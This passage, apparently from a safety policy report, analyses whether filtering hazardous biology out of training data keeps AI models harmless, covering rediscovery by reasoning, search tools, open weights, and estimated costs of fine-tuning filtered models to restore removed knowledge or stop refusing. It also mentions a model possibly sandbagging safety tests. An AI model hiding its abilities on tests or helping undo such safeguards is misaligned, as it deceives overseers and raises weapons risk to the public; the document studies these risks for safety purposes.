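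Bad output can be misleading too. Maccoby and Wang found that the improved method from *Reasoning Model Unlearning* made models produce repetitive or unfinished text on at least 95 per cent of prompts about the forgotten authors. Yan and colleagues found that other methods led models to replace the forgotten facts with plausible inventions. Both kinds of model would fail a closed-book test even if they still had the knowledge.

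To tell whether a model derived a fact or remembered it, a developer would need models that were never trained on that fact. One design uses three models of the same size with the same training in reasoning, and gives each the same questions and the same time to reason.

| Model | If reasoning can supply the fact | If only memory can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fact, then had it unlearned | May reach it | May reach it, if unlearning left it in the weights |
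| Never read the fact | Reaches it, more often with longer reasoning | Fails, however long it reasons |
| Never read the fact or the science behind it | Fails | Fails |

The model that never read the fact provides the main test. The model that also lacks the supporting science shows whether a success came from that science or from a leak in the filter or a guessable question. Training all three from scratch would be affordable only at small sizes, where models reason poorly. A small model's failure would therefore be weak evidence that a frontier model would also fail, but a success would be strong evidence against the derivation premise.

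### Could a strong reasoner discover it again?

The people who first discovered the filtered facts usually had less science to build on than a filtered model does, so critics of filtering argue that a strong enough reasoner could discover them again. The model would have an advantage over the original discoverers, because a user who asks for help with a goal has already revealed that it is worth pursuing. It could also reach the goal by a route that doesn't require the missing facts. Better filtering would not solve this, because the reasoning and general science that a model would use to rebuild hazardous knowledge also make it useful in medicine.

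Mathematical results from 2026 make this objection hard to dismiss. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also helped solve long-open problems before its release, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If a developer had filtered a known theorem out of such a model's training data, the model could quite possibly prove it anyway, because a theorem follows from its axioms and the proof needs no further facts about the world.

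Biology is different because the known facts often leave several answers open until somebody does the experiment. The people who discovered the hazardous facts needed experiments too. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its account of a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. It says AI has made the most visible progress in fields where people can check ideas without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on laboratory work. In the project, GPT-5 suggested ways to make a routine laboratory procedure more efficient, and its suggestions had to be tested over several rounds of laboratory experiments.

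Software is closer to mathematics, since a model can test a program immediately by running it. This may partly explain why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest large model, "Critical" for cybersecurity but "High", a lower level, for biology and chemistry, as Mowshowitz reports. The comparison is rough because the two scales have different criteria. Still, a safety argument based on missing knowledge should stop being valid sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, except where an attack depends on facts about one particular system.

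A model may be able to predict experimental facts well enough to be useful, even though nobody can deduce them with certainty. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. Experiments were still necessary to find out which designs worked. But a model that proposes good candidates reduces the number of experiments needed for rediscovery, as in the glaze example.

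### Measuring ability beyond the literature

Testing how well a model predicts experiments is difficult because the model may have already read the results. OpenAI avoids this problem in Bio-Probe, one of the biology evaluations in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the model can't have remembered the results, Bio-Probe tests derivation more directly than any exam on published science.

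The sample is small, however. If each of the 21 results counted as one yes-or-no prediction, coin tosses would get 15 or more right about 4 per cent of the time. Scientists also tend to test ideas they already believe, so most of the hypotheses might turn out to be true, and a model could then score well without understanding the biology. If the developer tested only the unfiltered twin of a filtered model, the Bio-Probe score would probably overstate the filtered model's ability. The twin can draw on published work close to the new experiment, which the filter would have removed if the subject was hazardous. Testing both models would show how much that literature matters.

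A model that predicts single experiments well may still not produce a working method. Suppose a procedure depends on ten experimental facts and a model has an 80 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 11 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). With a 95 per cent chance for each fact, it gets all ten right 60 per cent of the time, so a modest gain in predicting single experiments can greatly increase the chance of getting the whole procedure right. A user with a laboratory could do better by finding the wrong predictions and correcting them one at a time.

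OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench bears more on the necessity premise. It tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. OpenAI included the benchmark because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous ideas that nobody has anticipated. A developer can only filter out the routes to harm it knows about, so a model that is good at inventing methods is more likely to find one the filter didn't cover. A high score would not show that the model had found such a route, since a new way to predict protein stability may have no harmful use.

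OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. For a more direct check, it invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They used short, open-ended prompts, as a newcomer looking for dangerous ideas might. According to the passage Turner quotes, the experts judged the model weak at this and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is the best available evidence that a frontier model in late 2026 can't discover new biological dangers by reasoning alone. But the prompts imitated a newcomer's, and an expert who guided the model step by step might get further. The experts were also looking for new ideas, whereas a filtered model might only have to rediscover an old one, with a user who already knows it exists.

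Other tests also suggest slow change in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by an independent biosecurity group, found mixed results compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. Mowshowitz likewise reads the system card's biology tests as slightly down at the High level and slightly up at the Critical level. But he worries that the model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Sandbagging is a serious problem for a safety argument that rests on failed tests, because a model that hides its ability gets the same score as one that has none.

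### Help that does not need the missing facts

The necessity premise can also fail without any discovery. Much of what stops a novice is ordinary laboratory work, such as planning an experiment, reading an unclear result or finding out why something failed. A filter on hazardous subjects leaves a model's ability to help with this work largely intact, because biologists need the same help for harmless research.

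Current models are good at some of this work. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory practice, against a baseline of 21.6 per cent for human experts. The test doesn't separate what the model remembered from what it worked out, and a filtered model might score much lower. But the result suggests that text contains more practical know-how than the idea of tacit knowledge might imply.

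Answering questions about laboratory work is still easier than doing it. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. The paper notes that everyday results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss. The GPT-6.2 system card describes a simulated laboratory, built by Sequitur Research, in which the model had to plan and carry out weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. If models learn to run real laboratories, users will need less tacit knowledge.

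General help from a model makes the missing facts less important only where the user can do without them. If a weapon depends on one experimental fact, a novice helped by a model with excellent laboratory judgment but no access to that fact still has to run an experiment to find it. A developer therefore needs to identify only one removed fact that every practical route to the harm requires, that the retained science doesn't imply, and that would be hard to rediscover by experiment. Without such a fact, the safety argument depends on the model being too weak a reasoner to fill the gap, and the developer has to test that again with each more capable model.

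## How do search tools and new publications bring the knowledge back?

A filter removes copies of documents from a training collection, but the originals stay on journal websites and in archives, and scientists keep publishing more. So if a model has an unrestricted search tool, the access premise is false on the day of release. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included the right abstract, but a model using search would have to find that abstract itself, which is harder. A developer can also argue that a user who wanted the papers could have found them without the model.

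### How an agent finds and combines papers

An agent is a model that works in a loop with software tools, using each result to decide what to do next. Suppose the model whose developer removed everything about pottery gets a search tool, and a user asks how to reproduce an old grey-green glaze. A typical run might go like this:

1. The model splits the request into smaller questions, such as what went into the glaze and how hot the kiln had to be.
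2. It writes a search query. It doesn't know the vocabulary of the trade, so it tries something clumsy like "old green pottery coating ash".
3. The search tool returns titles and short extracts. The model picks a few, and the software copies the full text into the prompt.
4. One page uses the word "celadon". The model searches again with the right term and follows up the references in the papers it finds.
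5. It compares what the papers report, discards what looks unreliable, and writes an answer that no single paper contains.

Filtering still slows the model down. The model wastes its first query because it lacks the word "celadon", but it finds the word as soon as it opens an introductory article. It may also be bad at identifying which pottery papers to trust. That problem could last longer, since a reader with no background in a field can't easily tell a careful study from a bad one.

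A training filter can screen only the documents that existed when the developer collected the data. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic trained both models on public web text as of March 2025. No filter on that text could have screened a paper published in April 2025, but a search tool could have fetched it the day it appeared.

A developer can also filter the pages that the search tool returns, and can keep updating that filter. This works only while the model runs on the developer's servers, and it turns that part of the safety case into a control argument. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect their own search tool, and some of these models are already good at using one. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web before releasing its weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks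 of Open-Weight LLMs*).

### Scores with and without search

LitQA2, part of a set of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, consists of questions whose answers usually appear in one specific paper. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, compares several models on these questions, first from memory and then with a retrieval tool. The tool "dramatically lifts performance", and this was the only test in the comparison on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, the tool's library contained every paper the questions came from, so the models had to write a good query and read the result but didn't have to search the open web.

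*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) made the tasks more realistic. It has over 1,900 tasks, most of its questions are no longer multiple-choice, and models can use web search and run code. The tested models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original benchmark. Search helped most when the answer was in the text of a paper, a patent or a clinical trial record. It helped less when the answer was in a paper's supplementary files, and questions about specialised scientific databases remained among the hardest even with tools. Models could read a figure well when given the image, less well when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first.

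Laurent and colleagues point out that the main text of a paper is an incomplete account of the study, and that detailed methods often appear only in the supplement. So in early 2026, search probably restored the outline of a filtered subject better than its details. Developers shouldn't rely on this for long. Laurent and colleagues suspect that models struggle with supplements largely because the files come in so many formats, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix that. *LABBench2* also includes 150 questions about why an expert panel excluded a study from a review. Testing a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one with these questions, on the filtered subject, would show whether filtering impairs a model's judgement of sources.

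Wallace and colleagues tested the combination of search and hazardous biology more directly. They played the part of an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to get better at biology with a web browser. Although OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data, the model still improved substantially on many biology tests. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the model no longer refusing and being able to browse.

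Browsing barely helped the same model with cybersecurity. The model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped it progress in only 4 per cent. This fits the earlier contrast between software, where a model can test its own work, and biology, which depends more on experimental results. So for biology, the access premise is likely to fail before the derivation premise.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find that contained solutions to the cybersecurity challenges. They also blocked some sites in a biology test that asked the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, since it could have looked up the originals. Blocking makes sense in a test of skill, where looking up the answer is cheating. But a developer testing the access premise needs to measure whether the model can find the missing information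 online, and a real user would face no such block.

The finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss also comes from Wallace and colleagues. They compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about equally good at general science and mathematics. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the models differed in other ways and a model can probably learn most of what is in a large biology collection from half of it.

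None of these studies gave a search tool to both a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. Chen and colleagues listed a simpler version as future work, which would measure how much of the lost ability returns when the prompt includes the right text. Until someone runs the full experiment, developers can't say how much of a filter's effect remains when the model has a search tool.

### Anthropic's decision and O'Brien's reply

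In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering to protect against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that successful filtering would make jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the effect on the model's abilities was relatively small, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected the approach to become brittle as models did more of their own research with tools instead of relying on memory. Anthropic chose classifiers that monitor conversations, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

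Wei gave no figures. The small effect he described for narrow filtering agrees with Chen and colleagues' drop of 2.9 percentage points, but his claim about harm to science is a judgement and his claim about brittleness is a forecast. He added that Anthropic had "tried to filter this kind of data as well" without getting enough assurance. He may have meant filtering the pages that tools return or filtering training data that teaches a model to do research, which would be very different experiments.

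Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that the missing details could change the conclusion. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether it had used a plain word list or several stages of filtering, and what had replaced the deleted documents. In his own project, extra text on general biology had made up for most of the harmless knowledge the model lost through filtering. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or were longer tasks in which the model could act as an agent.

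The last question may explain most of the disagreement. O'Brien's filtered models scored near chance on a textbook-style test taken from memory. One commenter on the exchange believed Anthropic wanted a model that would be of little help even with search tools. If so, both men could be right.

O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. The developer would do most of the training on filtered data and then make two models from the result. Over 99 per cent of users would get the general model, which might have the biology knowledge of a first-year doctoral student. Registered biologists would get a dual-use model with further training on the removed text. This is a good answer to Wei's objection about usefulness, but the general model could still retrieve the removed papers with search tools unless the developer also restricted its searches.

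Another participant in the discussion asked what a perfect filter would achieve if the model could still search. They argued that a developer would need another safeguard to stop the model from using what it found, such as a monitor or training that made it decline, and that this safeguard would make the filter unnecessary.

That would be true if the monitor never missed anything, but real monitors do, and filtering gives them more chances to catch misuse. A model that knows the answer can give it directly, while a filtered model first has to send out a query and take in a page, and the developer can inspect both. Filtering can therefore make a hosted model safer, even though it can't support the claim that the model is incapable of harm. This benefit disappears with open-weight models because nobody is watching the searches, although O'Brien thinks filtering matters most for these models.

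### Did Anthropic filter Claude Opus 4?

One commenter in the same discussion claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related text out of Claude Opus 4's training data to bring the model below a capability threshold in its safety policy. According to the commenter, the model did not end up conclusively below that threshold.

Anthropic's publications support only the second half of this. When it released the model in May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. On the first half, the system card lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods Anthropic used to clean and filter the data, but "classification" could mean a weapons filter or a spam filter. The plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*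 (2025) relies on classifiers that monitor conversations, vetting of trusted users and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It doesn't include a pretraining filter, but the plan is for models that may have crossed the threshold, so it might leave out a filter meant to keep the model below it.

The claim is therefore unconfirmed. If it is true, the case shows how hard the burden of proof is to meet, because the filter may have removed a lot of knowledge and Anthropic still couldn't show that the model lacked enough of it. Either way, Anthropic no longer argues that its best models are incapable of this harm. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds.

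### "The user could search anyway"

A developer might accept that a filtered model can find the removed papers but argue that this doesn't matter, because the papers are public and a determined user could find them with an ordinary search engine, so the model adds nothing.

This argument is convincing for single facts, and Anthropic's safeguards partly reflect it. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company doesn't aim to block commonly available information, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. The argument is weaker when a task requires many facts from many papers. The user then has to know what to look for, understand the results, notice contradictions and fit the pieces together, and a model can do much of that work.

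Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a trial in which the company gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, scored 25 per cent. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, in both cases with the safeguards removed. The margins of error are wide (11 and 13 points), and every plan in the Opus 4 group contained critical failures. Still, the control group's lower score suggests that access to public information isn't all that matters.

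The trial doesn't show how Claude helped. It may have recalled facts that the control group failed to find, or it may have been better at explaining and combining facts that both groups had. A filter could remove only the first kind of help. Testing another group with a filtered model and a search tool would distinguish between these explanations. If that group scored close to 25 per cent, the filter would be very effective even with search available, but if it scored close to 63 per cent, the filter would have almost no effect.

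In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much chatbots help novices with computer-based biology, one participant without a chatbot said web searches and software documentation "felt completely ineffective". This person didn't know the basic terms and had to watch a whole video course to understand one standard algorithm. Another participant, who had chatbots, got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and turned to outside sources to resolve the contradiction. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a novice gets more from a model and a search engine together than from either alone.

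This argument is also an odd way to defend a filtered model. Most of what a filter removes is public text. If users can easily find and apply that text on their own, an unfiltered model would give them little extra help, and the developer had no reason to filter. If they can't, a model that finds and explains the text is giving them real help. The developer could reply that a model is more useful when it has learned a literature in training than when it has to look papers up. That may well be true, but the trial lacked the group needed to test it.

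The argument that a user could get the same help anyway also depends on which tools are used for comparison. Anthropic measures harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023, so the standard doesn't loosen as other companies release better models. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models available in 2025 and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. But they warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important. A developer who keeps updating the comparison could keep making the argument long after the total help available to a novice had become dangerous.

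### What a growing literature makes possible

Public documents can contain a discovery that nobody has made. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" and gave an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Some papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, the cells that form clots. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson read both and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients who had no underlying disease causing their symptoms, but not those who did.

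No document in either set contained the conclusion, so a filter that checks documents or search results one at a time would have had nothing to remove. To block a conclusion like Swanson's, a developer would have to recognise in advance which harmless papers become hazardous when combined, and anyone who could do that would already have made the discovery.

Swanson's example doesn't show that such discoveries are common or easy. Doctors still had to test his hypothesis in a trial, which confirmed only part of it. Most pairs of papers that share a term have no useful connection. "Fish oil may help" is also a much simpler idea than a laboratory procedure in which every step has to work.

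The number of possible connections between papers grows faster than the literature. A field with 1,000 papers has 499,500 possible pairs, and one with 2,000 has almost two million. If a field grows by 5 per cent a year, then two years after the developer collected its training data, about 9 per cent of the papers are new, but 18 per cent of the pairs include at least one new paper. Nearly all of these pairs are worthless, so the few valuable ones were hard to find when people had to do the reading. An agent that reads quickly and cheaply makes them easier to find.

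The Nth Country Experiment tested how far outsiders could get in designing a nuclear bomb using only public documents. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. A third physicist later replaced one of them. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts reportedly thought would have worked.

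They were like a model whose training data had been perfectly filtered but which could still search public sources. Secrecy had kept every weapons document from them, but they had learned general physics and could read whatever was public. A censor could have stopped them only by removing ordinary published science, which Wei thought would be too great a loss in biology. Most of their work was reading, calculating and combining information, all of which current models do well.

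But the physicists were not novices. They could also describe an experiment and have the laboratory's specialists calculate the result, which no real outsider could have arranged. They didn't produce nuclear material or build anything. Physicists can also calculate much more of a bomb's behavior than biologists can of a living organism's. The experiment shows that public sources can be enough for a design on paper. It is weaker evidence about biology, where much of the difficulty is in lab work that depends on tacit knowledge.

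### Restricting data at the source

If a model can find whatever is public, one response is to publish less. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each level. Their main concern was specialised AI models that learn from biological data rather than prose, but the restrictions would also stop a chatbot's search tool from fetching the data.

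| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Only for people with verified identities |
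| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | As for level 3, with screening in advance |

Approved researchers would run their code on the data inside the secure environments, and only checked results could leave. An independent US board would write the rules, which would also apply to privately funded scientists. Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, made poor predictions about viruses that infect humans after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Further training on human virus sequences improved its predictions.

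More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of such AI systems, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report concern that data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

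Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to new data, so anyone can still keep a copy of what scientists have already published. They would also lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives, and nobody could take the data back afterwards. They admit that they based the levels on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what a virus does, whereas some models can already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will replicate. If that approach keeps improving, the more tightly controlled levels will protect less.

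Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Bettelheim and Owens describe a threat assessment from September 2026 in which Anthropic linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around the company's access controls. Laboratories run by such actors can produce the data themselves and could publish it whatever the US board decided.

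Restrictions of this kind would slow the growth of the public literature without shrinking it. They would therefore support a knowledge-absence argument most for biological threats that nobody has created yet, and least for known weapons, on which the relevant papers may have been public for decades. Developers' tests for novices mostly cover known weapons. A fact satisfies the access premise as long as nobody publishes it, but an unpublished fact was never in the training data for a filter to remove, so the protection comes from secrecy rather than the filter.

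## How long does the argument last once a model's weights are public?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act when a safety argument fails. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published four months later. The model is about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap memory stick, and it runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access after release.

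For an open-weight model, the restoration premise therefore has to stay true as computing gets cheaper and as people publish new datasets and tools that make training easier. Falling prices alone limit how long that can last. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware.

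Suppose undoing a filter costs *C* dollars today, the people of concern can spend *B* dollars, and prices keep falling at this rate. They will be able to afford it after 5 × log(*C*/*B*) / log 20 years. If *C* is $1 million and *B* is $10,000, that is a little under eight years. Making the filter ten times as expensive to undo adds a little under four years. A developer could withdraw a hosted model in year seven, but it can't recall public weights, so it has to be satisfied on the day it releases them that eight years is enough.

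### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The best measurements of *C* come from models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of known chains. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter the training data. ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. They found that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody knows how much ability the filtering removed.

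In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald and eleven colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models on filtered data and matching models on unfiltered data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used model.

The team defined six sets of proteins, each inside the one before:

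- all viral proteins, plus close relatives of them found in other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms
- proteins of viruses that infect humans
- proteins of viruses that count as pathogens of concern
- proteins of influenza A

They trained models with each of the four widest sets removed, although at 3 billion parameters they could do this for only the two widest. They tested the models on viral and non-viral proteins that were in none of the models' training data.

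Filtering the training data made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter increased the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (a logarithmic unit of error) and changed the error on other proteins by no more than 0.006. A filter that removed only human-infecting viruses increased the error on viral proteins by nearly two thirds as much, although it removed 0.11 per cent of the training entries, compared with 4.8 per cent for the widest filter.

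The damage grew with model size, as it had in language models. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

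The effect was uneven. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for over three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's total decline in performance at filling in hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had worsened the ranking of mutations. In some other families, the filter made almost no difference to the rankings. Reporting only the average would therefore mislead readers about how much the filter had removed for any particular virus. The team trained each model only once, and for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when training stopped, so it might be larger in a fully trained model.

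These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which matters for vaccine research as well as for misuse. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk. A protein model also doesn't answer questions or explain laboratory procedures, so the results are weak evidence about whether a filtered chatbot would help a novice. They bear on language models only indirectly, by showing how much a filter removes and how hard that is to restore in a case where researchers had the resources to run all the comparisons.

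### The cost of restoring a protein model

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins withheld from training, and counted a model as recovered when it matched its unfiltered counterpart. Recovering a model with 3 billion parameters took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The table applies the same conversion to the computation they report for the other model sizes.

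| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The fine-tuning used less than 0.5% as much data as pretraining, so training an unfiltered model from scratch would have taken over two hundred times as much compute. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that probably wouldn't matter to someone who wants a model for viruses.

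Larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind their counterparts trained on unfiltered data and needed more data in total to recover. The share of the pretraining data needed for recovery therefore grew with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found in language models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected that larger models might need less data. They think the amount needed could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

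Two increases in model size are too few to show how the cost of the harder recovery grows with size. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, it grew almost as fast as the square of the model's size. Between 650 million and 3 billion, it grew roughly in proportion to size. For a model with 300 billion parameters, a hundred times larger than the largest one tested, proportional growth gives a cost of $5,000 to $8,000, and quadratic growth gives $470,000 to $790,000. Even the highest of these figures would fall to about $40,000 in five years if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate implied by the AlphaFold 2 estimate.

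Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. The team fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have let through. Its average score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered version. On a separate collection of viral tests, the fine-tuning closed 33 per cent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained. But restricting access to viral data would not have prevented this partial recovery. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning a filtered language model on harmless text restored no measurable ability.

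Restoration also took little computing in experiments on Evo 2. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* puts the computing needed at less than one H100-hour, or under $4 at the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Righetti and colleagues spent about $760, including fees for an AI coding assistant, and achieved only a partial recovery. Their model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses was not statistically significant.

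The labour matters more than the $760. One of the three, Kamile Lukosiute, had no background in biology and did the work in a weekend with Anthropic's Claude Code. A specialist had needed several weeks for a similar experiment. The comparison overstates how much the assistant helped, because Lukosiute is an AI engineer and could build on published code that the specialist didn't have. Still, coding assistants are quickly making the skill to fine-tune a model less scarce, which weakens a developer's argument that attackers lack it.

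### What fifty dollars buys in a language model

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of repeating one fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered language models on hazardous papers. *Deep Ignorance* reports 17 hours on two processors, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover four runs. A single run would then take about 10 processor-hours and cost $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If one run took the full 17 hours on both processors, it would cost $170, which most people who wanted to do it could still easily afford.

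They also say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 and that recovering the lost performance takes 305 million tokens. Both claims go beyond what the experiment showed. O'Brien and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report that their filtered model resisted throughout and still performed well below the unfiltered model at the end. So $50 buys only a partial recovery, and a full one would cost more by an unknown amount.

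The protein models probably recovered fully because the team gave them back the same material that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed roughly 35 million documents, but they fine-tuned their models on only about 24,000 papers. Many of the removed documents were harmless, but others may have contained background that helps a model learn from the papers. The tests also differed. The protein models had to predict more sequences of the kind they had just been trained on, whereas the language models had to answer exam questions about the papers' content.

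A run a hundred times longer would cost only about $5,000. But the original run used 305 million tokens, or about 12,500 for each paper, so it probably went through the collection only once or twice. A much longer run would mostly repeat the same text, so anyone who wanted to continue would need more data. A user may also not need to recover all the missing knowledge, since a model that has regained half of it could be dangerous if that half includes the facts needed to cause harm. The cost of matching an unfiltered model is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of causing harm, and could be far higher.

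Neither the $50 nor the $79 includes the cost of finding and preparing the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues think leaving it out is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but they note that this may not hold for other kinds of data. The omission could matter a great deal for hazardous biology text, since the WMDP papers and questions alone cost over 4,000 times the estimated price of the run. Righetti and colleagues give a more extreme example from ordinary science, AlphaFold 2, which learned from a public collection of protein structures that cost about $12 billion to build.

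If data is the main expense in restoring the missing knowledge, the cost will fall less smoothly than the price of computing. It could stay high for years and then drop to almost nothing when one person publishes a well-prepared dataset. As with the weights, nobody could reliably withdraw the dataset once it was public.

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

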